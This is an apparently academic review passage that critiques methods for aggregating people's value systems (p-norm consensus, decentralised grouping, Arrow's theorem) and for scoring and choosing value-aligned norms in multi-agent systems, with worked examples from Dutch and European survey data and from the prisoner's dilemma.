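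The team also combined the value systems of 34 European countries, using survey answers on religion, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. With countries weighted by population, the consensus ranks permissiveness above religiosity at $p=1$, where religiosity gets 0.444. From $p=3$ religiosity ranks first, and at $p=\infty$ it reaches 0.58, halfway between the Czech Republic (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). The population weights drop out of the formula at $p=\infty$, so Georgia counts as much as Germany would with the same score, and the countries in between have no effect.

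A consensus on what a value means can also produce an interpretation that nobody holds. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine two people who both put security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other strict gun control. Their consensus also ranks security first, but interprets it as something halfway between their views. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, for example into private and public security, or leaving it out of the consensus when interpretations are too far apart.

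They also propose choosing the consensus value system whose ranking of actions differs least from the rankings that people's own value systems produce. This would fix the problem in the camera example, since both residents rank the cameras above the lighting. It is only a proposal so far, and the calculation gets harder as the number of possible actions grows.

### Whether p stands for an ethical theory

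Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p$ the "ethical principle". If each person's loss equals her distance from the consensus, then $p=1$ minimises the total loss, which is what a utilitarian wants, and $p=\infty$ minimises the largest loss, which they connect with John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Both inferences are valid, but they depend heavily on equating loss with distance.

In the example with three weights, the person at 0.9 could move to 0.3 or to 1 without changing the consensus at $p=1$. But a utilitarian sum is supposed to respond to how much people care. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists the utilitarian sum's lean towards minorities with strong opinions as a drawback. A median hardly leans that way. If being twice as far from the consensus hurts four times as much, minimising the total loss gives the mean, 0.4. A utilitarian could choose $p=1$ or $p=2$, depending on how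 disagreement affects people, which the value systems don't record.

The Rawlsian reading has a different weakness. Rawls was concerned with people who have the least, for example in income and opportunities, but the person furthest from the consensus may be rich and just have unusual values. Abia and colleagues recommend a high $p$ for cities where a few residents need ramps instead of stairs and would never win a vote on it. They also suggest $p=1$ for a city that wants to limit the influence of a small group trying to undermine the process. The formula treats both minorities the same way, so the organiser has to decide who deserves more influence before choosing $p$.

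At $p=\infty$, the formula also minimizes the largest disagreement on any single number, which may not belong to the unhappiest person. Someone who disagrees moderately with all thirty entries in the energy table counts for less than someone who disagrees strongly with one. Abia and colleagues avoid this by computing one distance per person and applying $p$ only when combining people. Using $p=\infty$ also rewards exaggeration, since the person at 0.9 can pull the consensus from 0.5 to 0.55 by reporting 1. At $p=1$, exaggerating does not help her.

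So choosing $p$ is a choice about fairness, because it sets how many small disagreements it takes to outweigh a large one. Calling that a choice between ethical theories overstates it. The meaning of a given $p$ also varies with the data. The consensus is equally far from both extremes near $p=3$ in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data.

Somebody still has to choose $p$. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose asking the participants instead of leaving the choice to the designer. In their example, Alice wants hospital resources shared so that all patients count equally, and Charlie wants the greatest total benefit. Each states how strongly they prefer one principle to the other, and a program turns the answers into a single $p$, such as 2.3. People can hold a principle even when it works against them.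 Charlie, for example, may favour the greatest total benefit and still end up far from a new metro station. But the program also needs a $p$ to combine the participants' views about principles, and somebody has to choose that one too. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine the views under many values of $p$ and average the results, a method that no participant chose.

### Letting groups form

At $p=2$, the three people who gave safety 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 get a consensus of 0.4, which isn't close to what any of them gave. The first two could easily agree with each other. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people form groups, each with its own consensus, without a central computer that collects everyone's data.

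In their method, a value system consists of a matrix and a list of weights that add up to 1. The matrix has a row for each option and a column for each value. In their example, four friends rate a private car and car sharing from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend thinks he drives badly, so he gives the private car only 3 for safety.

Each person also has two tolerance bounds, one for the matrix and one for the weights, which are meant to limit how far she will go to reach an agreement. Two people are linked if their matrices and their weights are both closer together than the stricter person's bounds. A person's satisfaction with a proposed matrix $X$ is

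$$u_i(X)=-\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\frac{\left(X[k,j]-M_i[k,j]\right)^2}{\left(1-b_i[j]\right)^2}.$$

Here $M_i[k,j]$ is the score she originally gave option $k$ under value $j$, and $b_i[j]$ is her weight for that value. Satisfaction is highest, at zero, when the proposal equals her own matrix. It falls faster for values she cares about more, because a larger weight makes the denominator smaller.

Everyone then revises their matrix in rounds:

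$$X_i(t+1)=P\Big[X_i(t)+\varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}\big(X_j(t)-X_i(t)\big)+\alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i\big(X_i(t)\big)\Big].$$

The sum pulls person $i$ towards her current neighbours $N_i(t)$, and the last term pulls her back towards her original opinion. $P$ moves any score outside the scale to the nearest permitted one. The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks over time, so linked people eventually agree. The weights follow the same rule. After each round, the program checks who is still within whose bounds, then removes and adds links. People who remain connected, directly or through others, form a group, and the group's consensus maximises the sum of its members' satisfaction.

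For the private car's safety, the four friends' scores are 7, 3, 3 and 1, and their weights on safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If they all ended up in one group, the consensus score would be about 3.1, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The bad driver cares most about safety, and his score counts four times as much as the score of the friend who cares least. Giving people more say over the values they care about is reasonable, but it also rewards anyone who overstates a weight.

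The definition of the problem requires each group's consensus to lie within every member's bounds, but the rule for links does not guarantee this. It compares neighbours' current positions with each other and never checks how far a person has moved from her original position. Suppose five people score an option 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with tolerances slightly above 1. Each is linked to the next, so their positions move closer together and can all settle on 3. The people at the ends have then moved by 2, almost twice what they were willing to accept.

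Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the value systems of the 876 participants in the Dutch consultation who had explained their choices. Nobody had asked them how far they would compromise, so the team derived four pairs of bounds from the distances between participants and gave everyone the same pair in each run.

| Bounds set at | Groups | Average distance between weights within a group |
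|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | not given |
| Median distance | 8 | 0.08 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 0.12 |
| Largest distance | 1 | 0.25 |

The 45 groups were one large group and many tiny ones, often with only one member. The team considered eight groups the best compromise between satisfaction and a result that people can interpret.

On the European data, the method produced 11 groups, then 2, then 1 as the bounds grew. With two groups, most Eastern European countries joined Italy and Portugal in a more religious group, and mostly Western European countries formed a more permissive one. This split is plausible, but the paper also says that the more religious group views divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples more favourably. The country figures in Lera-Leri's study suggest the opposite. Religious respondents score −0.50 on divorce in Georgia, where 94% of people consider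 religion important, and 0.19 in the Netherlands, where 32% do. The paper has probably swapped the labels of the two groups.

### How much of the gain comes from having more groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a substantial improvement in individual satisfaction over Lera-Leri's method. Some improvement was certain, because when a group splits in two, each half can keep the old consensus or find a better one, so total satisfaction can't fall. For three people with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and squared distance from the consensus as the loss, a single group has a total loss of 0.38. Grouping the first two people and leaving the third alone reduces the loss to 0.005. Three groups of one reduce it to zero, so by this measure the best result comes from not combining the value systems at all.

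The comparison also uses the quantity that the new method maximises, whereas Lera-Leri's method minimises a different one. A fairer test would hold the number of groups fixed and compare different ways of forming them. This is why Holgado-Sánchez's team, which also divides a society into groups, checks how much the groups differ as well as how well they represent their members. The European result is more informative here than the 45 Dutch groups, because going from one group to just two already narrowed the spread of satisfaction considerably. Finding out whether people would accept their group's consensus would require asking them.

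### When there can be only one policy

Dividing people into groups helps most when each group can have its own policy. For example, an app can apply one definition of fairness for single parents and another for volunteers who support older people. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, which would work if people who agree also live near each other. They also mention election campaigns aimed at particular groups, though these would more clearly benefit the candidates than the groups.

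Dividing people into groups shows how they disagree, but a municipality may still have to choose one policy for everybody. In the eight-group division, each of the six options ranks first or joint first in at least one group and last or joint last in at least one other.

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest, as future work, finding a consensus in each community and then combining the results. The outcome depends on how much weight each community gets. If the city takes the mean within each group and weights the groups by size, it gets the mean of the whole population. If every group counts equally, people in small groups gain influence. In the example, combining the pair's consensus of 0.15 with the single person's 0.9 would then give 0.525 instead of 0.4.

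The effect can be drastic in the Dutch data. Participants gave the option of becoming a major energy supplier an average of 4.7 points out of 100, fewer than any other option. Yet if each of the eight groups had one vote, that option would beat four of the other five in direct comparisons and tie with the fifth. A city that can adopt only one policy would do better to use the groups to learn what each side objects to, and then decide by counting people rather than groups.

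### Values without a common scale

Some critics would reject these calculations for any choice of $p$. They argue that a single score requires a common scale on which a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, and that some values have no such scale. They conclude that a total score depends on an exchange rate somebody made up.

Adding up scores requires values to be commensurable, meaning that they can be measured on a common scale. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that their consequentialist view "eventually commits to commensurable values", although they leave open how to combine them. The evidence against commensurability comes from cases in which a small improvement doesn't settle a choice. Suppose a resident must choose between a plan that keeps her street quiet and a plan that gets her to work faster, and she considers neither better. If the plans were exactly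 equal to her, shortening the faster journey by another ten seconds should make her prefer it. Many people in her position would still be undecided, so the plans weren't equal to them, and no pair of numbers represents their view.

A defender can reply that the undecided resident may only be unsure of her own exchange rate between quiet and speed. People do choose between the two, for instance when they decide where to live. But a choice made under pressure doesn't show that the chooser had a rate in mind, and she may choose differently next time. Holgado-Sánchez's team accepts that incommensurable values can leave people's preferences incomplete. Yet its model defines a value system as a complete ranking of all options, so it can't represent the resident's indecision.

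If the city sets a threshold, or aspiration level, for each value, it can require at least 0.5 for quiet and 0.5 for speed without setting an exchange rate between them. If no plan meets both thresholds, the city must lower one, and deciding which one means making the trade-off it had hoped to avoid. If several plans meet both, the thresholds don't rank them.

The city can also use a partial order, which ranks one plan above another only if the first is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Nobody has to compare quiet with speed, but many pairs of plans remain unranked. If scores on five values were independent, one of two plans would beat the other on all five in only about 1 in 16 comparisons.

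Using a range of weights is a middle option between a partial order and a single total. If a plan gains 2 points of quiet and loses 1 point of speed, it is a net gain for anyone who gives speed a weight below two thirds. If all residents' weights for speed lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the city can adopt the plan without knowing or agreeing on the exact figure. This seems the most useful approach because it requires comparing the values only as precisely as the decision needs. It fails for someone who won't name even a range, and for that person the city can use only thresholds or a partial order.

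### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and at least two people, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | One way to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rankings | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Vote only on questions where opinions line up, such as a speed limit |
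| A full group ranking | The group ranks every pair of options, without cycles | Accept a partial order |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Combine scores and weights separately, as in the camera example |
| Independence | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Give points for positions in a ranking |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | Let one person decide |

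The conditions can conflict, for example when three residents rank three plans for the short cut between the bridges. The first resident prefers closing it to charging a toll, and a toll to leaving it open. The second prefers the toll, then leaving it open, then closing it. The third prefers leaving it open, then closing it, then the toll. By majority vote, closing beats the toll, the toll beats leaving it open, and leaving it open beats closing, so the group ranking is circular.

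The theorem applies to values as well as to people. A rule that combines separate rankings of the plans by safety, quiet and speed into one ranking is subject to the same conditions. A dictator here is a value that always prevails, with the others only breaking ties. Some people would accept such a value, for instance in a hospital that always puts patients' survival first, though few would accept a dictator among residents.

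Dropping the condition that people may rank options in any order works for simple questions. If everyone has a favourite speed limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every other limit in a majority vote. When several values are involved, opinions rarely fit this pattern. Another approach is to accept a partial order, which ranks two plans only when everybody agrees. This satisfies all the remaining conditions, but in effect it lets any resident veto a change from the present plan, which favours those who already like that plan.

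Unanimity is the hardest condition to give up, and it is worrying that a method can violate it without anyone noticing. Independence is easier to give up, and some tools in this field already do without it. For example, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues ranked the options within each group using TOPSIS, a standard technique that compares every option with an imaginary best and an imaginary worst one. TOPSIS builds both from the scores of the available options, so adding an option that nobody wants can reverse the order of two others.

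The most common reply is that the rule in Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, while satisfaction functions give scores. For example, the three residents could rate each plan from 0 to 1.

| | Close | Toll | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second resident | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Third resident | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The toll now wins clearly, and the circle is gone. But this assumes that a point means the same for every resident. If the short cut is the only way to the third resident's workshop, she may have ten times as much at stake as the others. If we multiply her scores by ten, leaving the short cut open wins with 10.2 points, against 7 for closing it and 6.9 for the toll.

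Abia and colleagues point to Amartya Sen's work as a way of bringing comparisons between people into the aggregation of value systems. Sen also showed that using scores doesn't avoid Arrow's result if the scores can't be compared between people. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the best and worst outcomes matter equally to everyone. A city can defend that assumption as a form of equal treatment, much as it defends one vote per person, but not as a measurement of how much people care.

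### Who has to agree, and who is left out

*Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions* assumes that the stakeholders who take part in the design can agree on the values and goals, how to score and combine them, what the governance instruments achieve, and the criteria for measuring alignment. Stakeholders can still differ, because each keeps her own values and scoring functions, and a separate assessment covers how acceptable the system is to each of them.

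The assumption is more plausible for procedures than for values. People who disagree about cameras can still agree to settle the matter by a vote, perhaps most easily before they know which side will win. Agreeing on everything in the list is much harder. In the example of the short cut, the choice between a majority vote, a total score and a partial order largely determines the plan, so residents who see this have as much reason to argue about the rule as about the road.

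A ticket shop with one owner, one builder and a few types of users may well reach such a consensus, partly because unhappy users can go elsewhere, whereas residents can't easily switch to another city. "Users" is also a single category in the scheme, although it may contain thousands of people with opposing interests, and someone has to represent them.

The people who do take part are rarely typical of the population. Abia and colleagues discuss participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a city's money. Paris has one of the most successful, and its 137,622 participants in 2023 were about 6.5% of the population. Some research suggests that participants tend to be wealthier than average. In the Dutch consultation, the combined value systems also leave out the 500 people who distributed their points without giving reasons.

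Abia and colleagues propose to correct for this with a value system that represents the whole population. They cite Serramia and colleagues, who found that a budget based on both the votes and such a value system could largely satisfy participants and non-participants alike. The correction depends on a survey reaching people who don't vote on budgets, many of whom probably don't answer surveys either.

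The decentralised method instead leaves out anyone who refuses to compromise. She ends up in a group of one, with a consensus that suits her perfectly. This gives her freedom if she can also have her own policy, but if the city adopts a single policy by counting people, she has lost the chance to win others over.

Citizens' assemblies and similar forms of deliberation let participants hear arguments they had overlooked, and participants may accept a compromise more willingly than a consensus calculated by a formula. Abia and colleagues also list the drawbacks: discussions take a lot of time, a second assembly might reach a different result, and groups can silence dissenters or push each other towards extremes. Getting people to attend is also hard, and those who work nights or look after children are likely to be missing from assemblies as well as from surveys.

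## Calculating how well a rule serves a value

A city that can score the states of its traffic still needs a way to score a rule. A toll or a street closure affects thousands of journeys, each of which can turn out in several ways. Sierra and colleagues proposed a formula for scoring rules, called the degree of alignment, and several later papers build on it.

### A rule as a change in what actions lead to

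In the model, the world consists of states, actions and transitions. A transition is a state, an action and the state the action leads to. A norm changes the transitions. For example, receiving a salary raises a worker's money by the full amount without taxes, but by only 80% of that amount with a 20% tax. A norm can also remove a transition, as closing the short cut would.

A path is a chain of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. To score a norm, Sierra and colleagues take all the paths that are possible once the norm applies. They then average the preference function Prf, which compares the states before and after a transition, over every transition on those paths:

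$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}_v\left(s^{p}_{d-1},\,s^{p}_{d}\right)}{\sum_{p}|p|}.$$

Here $n$ is the norm, $v$ is the value, $|p|$ is the number of transitions in path $p$, and $s^p_d$ is the state after the $d$-th transition in $p$. The score lies between −1 and 1. Sierra and colleagues interpret a positive score as alignment and a negative score as misalignment, and compare two norms by subtracting one score from the other.

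Most systems have too many paths to list. For example, two players who each choose between two moves per round can play ten rounds of a game in over a million ways. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw paths of equal length at random and average over those.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) applies the formula to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 6, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 0.

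They measure equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. If the players have $x$ and $y$ after a round, the preference is

$$\mathrm{Prf}_{\text{equality}}=1-2\,\frac{|x-y|}{x+y},$$

which is 1 when the two have the same amount and −1 when one of them has everything. After a single round, it is therefore 1 if they made the same move and −1 if they didn't. If the first player cooperates with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the degree of alignment with equality is

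$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)-p(1-q)-(1-p)q=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Players who decide by tossing a coin ($p=q=0.5$) get 0.

Now add a norm that makes a lone defector pay 3 to the cooperator.

| First player | Second player | Payoffs without the norm | Equality | Payoffs with the norm | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6 | 1 | 6, 6 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 9 | −1 | 3, 6 | 1/3 |
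| Defects | Cooperates | 9, 0 | −1 | 6, 3 | 1/3 |
| Defects | Defects | 3, 3 | 1 | 3, 3 | 1 |

Alignment with equality becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}(2p-1)(2q-1)$. For the coin-tossers, it rises from 0 to 2/3, but their average payoff stays at 4.5 because the norm only moves money between them.

The norm also changes the players' incentives. Without it, a player earns 3 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. With it, she gets 6 if the other cooperates and 3 if the other defects, whichever move she makes herself, so she has no selfish reason to prefer either move. If the payment were 4, she would earn 1 more by cooperating than by defecting in both cases.

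Suppose a payment of 4 persuades two players who always defected to cooperate. Their payoffs double from 3 to 6, but alignment with equality stays at 1 because the two payoffs are equal before and after. A designer who scored the norm by equality alone would miss this gain.

### When each player pursues a value

Montes and Sierra ran the game without any such norm, for ten rounds at a time, and estimated each degree of alignment from 10,000 sampled paths. They scored personal gain as well as equality. For personal gain, winning 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round counts as −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1.

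They then asked where the players would settle if each tried to maximise alignment with her own value. An alignment equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can raise her alignment by changing only her strategy. It is the Nash equilibrium of game theory with alignment in place of payoffs. A combination has Pareto optimal alignment if no other combination raises one player's alignment without lowering another's.

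In one set of runs, both players cooperated at a fixed rate. In the other, only the second player did, while the first reacted to the previous round. For example, she could copy the other player's last move (tit-for-tat) or cooperate unless both had just defected. The table shows the reported equilibria.

| First player's value | Second player's value | Both at fixed rates | First player reacts |
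|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Any equal rates | Both cooperate |
| Gain | Gain | Both defect | Both defect |
| Gain | Equality | Both defect | Both defect |
| Equality | Gain | Both defect | Both cooperate |

In the third row, both players end up defecting even though one of them values equality. The selfish player defects whatever the other does, and the other can keep things equal only by defecting too. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, because if both cooperated, the selfish player's alignment would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 and the other's would stay at 1.

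In the last row, the player who can react cares about equality and uses tit-for-tat, so her selfish opponent earns more by cooperating. The outcome depends on the values of the player who can react. This may be useful to a city that can program its own buses but not private cars.

The entry "any equal rates" can't be quite right. Montes and Sierra took it from a plot of a ten-by-ten grid of cooperation rates. Both players have the same equality score, so if every pair of equal rates were an equilibrium, the score would have zero slope in either player's rate at each of those pairs, and it would be the same for all equal rates. But the score is 1 when both players always cooperate or both never do, and lower in between. If the second player cooperates nine times in ten, the first scores about 0.78 by matching that rate and about 0.83 by always cooperating. Players who care about equality do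 better by behaving alike than very differently, but most of the equilibria on the plot are only approximate.

### Scoring changes, levels or endings

The formula averages Prf over transitions, and Prf can depend on the states both before and after each transition. Sierra and colleagues' strictest reading of equality subtracts one from the other, so it measures how much equality changes. Montes and Sierra's 2020 version uses only the state after each round, so it measures how equal that state is. Both fit the definition, but they can give very different results.

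Suppose a city tries two rules for a noisy street over three years, with a satisfaction function that is 0 when the street is noisy and 1 when it is quiet. Under the first rule, the street becomes quiet at once, so satisfaction, including the starting state, is 0, 1, 1, 1. Under the second, it becomes quiet only in the last year, so satisfaction is 0, 0, 0, 1. The table adds two streets that were quiet from the start.

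| Satisfaction over time | Average change | Average level after each step | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Scoring changes gives the first two rules the same 1/3, although one of them leaves residents with two more noisy years. The reason is that the intermediate states cancel out when we add up the changes:

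$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\left[F(s_d)-F(s_{d-1})\right]=F(s_l)-F(s_0).$$

The total change along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends. This total is divided by the number of steps, so an improvement from 0 to 1 scores 1/3 over three years and 1/10 over ten. This makes scores for paths of different lengths hard to compare.

Using the level in every year seems better for quiet and safety, because people live through every year. The final level is enough for a goal such as finishing a bridge, where progress halfway through matters little.

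The self-driving car example in *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) shows the problem with measuring changes. The car can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps it in the safe state, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. A norm of driving fast when safe can lead to the unsafe state (a change of −0.2) and then to an accident (−0.4), and the paper gives it an average of about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a score of 0 is supposed to mean neither aligned nor misaligned, which is odd for a norm that always keeps the car safe.

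They mainly extend the original model by restating it as a Markov decision process, the usual framework in reinforcement learning, where an action can lead to several states with known probabilities. This would let them give likely paths more weight, but their formula still counts all paths equally. They also describe transitions as deterministic, even though the example lists probabilities. In the example, driving slowly keeps the car safe with a probability of only 0.9. If the car became unsafe the rest of the time, the first step would score −0.02 instead of 0.

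Barez and Torr also average within each path before averaging across paths, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool all transitions. If one path has a single transition that scores 1, and another has nine that each score 0, pooling gives 1/10 and averaging by path gives 1/2. The two methods agree when all paths have the same length. Barez and Torr's version clarifies the original more than it extends it, and they acknowledge its limits, including that nobody had tested it on real data.

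### Which paths count, and how much

Sierra and colleagues treat all transitions as equally likely, which they say is unrealistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means assuming that each player cooperates half the time, at random, and the norm then adds 2/3 to alignment with equality. If both players cooperate 90% of the time, the norm adds only 0.24, because there is little inequality to correct. If one cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10%, it adds 1.09. A city that ignored how people behave could easily rank two norms in the wrong order. It would also miss any change in behaviour that a norm causes.

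The timing of effects also matters. Montes and Sierra mention discounting, which gives later transitions less weight, but leave it to future work. Sierra and colleagues suggest that someone might instead want to give the distant future more weight. Scoring changes works badly with that weighting. If the weight doubles each year over three years, the rule that quietens the street at once scores 1/7, and the rule that does so two years later scores higher, at 4/7, despite the delay. Scoring levels gives the first rule 1 and the second 4/7, so it is the better method for anyone who wants to give the future more weight.

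An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose one rule scores 0.5 on every path, and another scores 0.51 on 999 paths out of 1,000 and −1 on the remaining one, where a bus crashes into a crowd. The second rule has the higher average, about 0.508. Because the scale stops at −1, the crash can't score lower than that, however many people die.

Random sampling makes this worse, because the sample may not include the disaster. If it happens on one path in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 paths will miss it about nine times in ten. If no crash occurs in 10,000 simulated mornings, the city can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or roughly one crash every nine years. The city could report the worst paths separately from the average, or treat a crash as a critical state and set a limit on its probability. To estimate very small probabilities, it would need to deliberately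 simulate dangerous situations rather than rely on random sampling to produce them.

### Searching for the best settings

A computer that can score one norm can score thousands and keep the best. Montes and Sierra (2022) do this in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* for norms with adjustable numbers, such as tax rates. They score only the final state of each path and define alignment as the average satisfaction in that state.

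Their example is a society of 200 agents, with wealth drawn at random between 0 and 100. At each step the society ranks its members by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms apply:

- a tax rate for each group;
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%;
- the probability of catching an evader, which can't exceed one half;
- the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

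Ten of the agents always try to evade tax, however likely they are to be caught. So the model can show how a fine takes money from evaders, but not whether it deters anyone.

Equality is highest when the Gini index is zero. Montes and Sierra use "fairness" more narrowly than usual, to mean that evaders should end up in the poorest group. They combine the two values by multiplying their scores, and make the result negative if both scores are negative.

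A genetic algorithm searches for the best settings of the norms. It starts with 100 random settings and scores each by simulating 500 paths of ten steps. It then repeatedly creates new settings by blending the numbers of two parents, each chosen as the better of two settings drawn at random. The five best settings pass unchanged to the next generation. The table shows the winners' scores.

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
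|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best for the combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Best for the lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Under the norms that are best for equality, every group pays between 20% and 35% in tax, and the money is redistributed roughly evenly. Almost everyone ends up with similar wealth, but most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. The norms in the last row come from a search that maximises the lower of the two alignments. Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree $d$ under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least $d$, so equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.74 under these norms.

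Under the norms that are best for fairness, the richest two groups are taxed at around 70%, and the middle group, which contains few evaders, receives 42% of the fund. The poorest group pays 1% and gets back 2% of the fund, so anyone who falls into it stays there, whether or not they evade taxes. The group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding people are in it even when the fairness score is perfect. This can happen because the definition of fairness counts only where evaders end up, so the search didn't take into account the effect on anyone else. The designer can at least notice this, since the tax rates are easy to read.

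The search keeps whichever setting scored best in a limited number of random runs, so some of that setting's lead is probably luck. Scoring it again on new runs would correct for this.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats each value as a separate objective, whether or not the values are compatible, and lets different groups of agents hold different values. Searches of this kind usually return several settings, none of which scores higher than another on every value. The city then compares their trade-offs and chooses a setting, instead of deciding in advance how to combine the scores.

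### Dividing the credit among rules

A designer who has found a good set of norms may want to know how much each one contributes to alignment. Testing each norm alone can be misleading. Suppose a speed limit alone raises alignment with safety by 0.1, speed cameras alone add nothing, and the two together add 0.7. If the limit is added first, it contributes 0.1 and the cameras contribute 0.6. If the cameras are added first, they contribute nothing and the limit contributes 0.7. Averaged over both orders, the limit contributes 0.4 and the cameras 0.3. Each average is that norm's Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's gains among its members.

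With four norms there are 24 possible orders. To remove a norm, Montes and Sierra set its numbers to a baseline that leaves the society unchanged: no taxes, an equal share of the fund for each group, no detection and no fines. The *Shapley calculator*, a software component from the European research project VALAWAI, does the same calculation for other models. In the tax example, the credit is divided among the norms as follows.

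| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| **Gain over no norms** | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Each column should add up to the gain in its last row. The third column adds up to 0.83, which is too far from its gain to be a rounding error, so at least one of its numbers is probably wrong. That makes the surprising zero for tax rates hard to trust.

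Redistribution's credit of 0.03 for equality depends on the baseline the designer picks, so it doesn't show that redistribution hardly matters. The baseline already gives each group an equal share of the fund, which is close to what the best norms do, so "removing" redistribution leaves most of it in place. The requirement that nothing changes under the baseline doesn't determine how the fund is split, because the fund is empty when nobody pays tax. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also meet the requirement, and redistribution would then earn a lot of credit.

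A Shapley value of zero doesn't always mean that a norm is useless, because the norm may help in some combinations and do harm in others. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a value of zero is useless if adding a norm never lowers alignment. In their example, this condition held only for the norms that were best for equality.

### Choosing rules from a list

Many rules have no number to adjust. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) choose the best set from a list of candidate norms, each of which obliges, permits or prohibits an action.

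The calculation starts with two scores between −1 and 1 for each action under each value, which judge how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and how praiseworthy it is not to. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result gives how far an obligation to perform the action promotes the value. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and the decision-maker sets what fraction of the obligation's number a permission gets. In an example where people walking between two places come across rubbish, civility ranks above timeliness, so civility gets a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1.

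| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up rubbish that blocks your way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean up all the rubbish you see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| You may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Any two of these norms either conflict or overlap, so the method can pick only one, and it picks the first. The weight of 2 comes from a convention for turning rankings into numbers, but the method would pick the same norm for any weight on civility between 1.25 and 5.

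Thirty candidate norms can form over a billion possible sets. Serramia and colleagues give each norm a variable that is 1 if the set includes it and 0 if it doesn't, and require the variables of two clashing norms to add up to at most 1. Standard optimisation software can then find the set with the highest total, usually without trying every set.

They illustrate the method with survey data from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The values are religiosity and permissiveness, and the norms permit or prohibit two actions, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The weight of religiosity is the share of respondents who call religion important, and its judgement of an action is their average answer to a question about that action. The weight and judgement for permissiveness are the share and average answer of the other respondents. The resulting norms permit both actions in Sweden and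 the Czech Republic and prohibit both in Albania.

The values don't affect this result, because multiplying each group's average by its share of the population and adding the two gives the average of the whole population. Sweden's score for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, which is the average Swedish answer on a scale from −1 to 1. The method amounts to permitting whatever the average respondent approves of. The adoption score also comes from a question about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as others, not whether the law should let them adopt. The method gives no special protection to the couples' own interests, and Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian. The values would affect the result if the judgements came from another source, such as experts on what each action does for a value.

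In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe another problem with adding up scores, which affects their own earlier work. Suppose three values have weights of 4, 2 and 1. One norm that fully promotes the most important value scores 4, while five norms that fully promote only the least important value score 5 together. If the two options exclude each other, the method selects the five norms.

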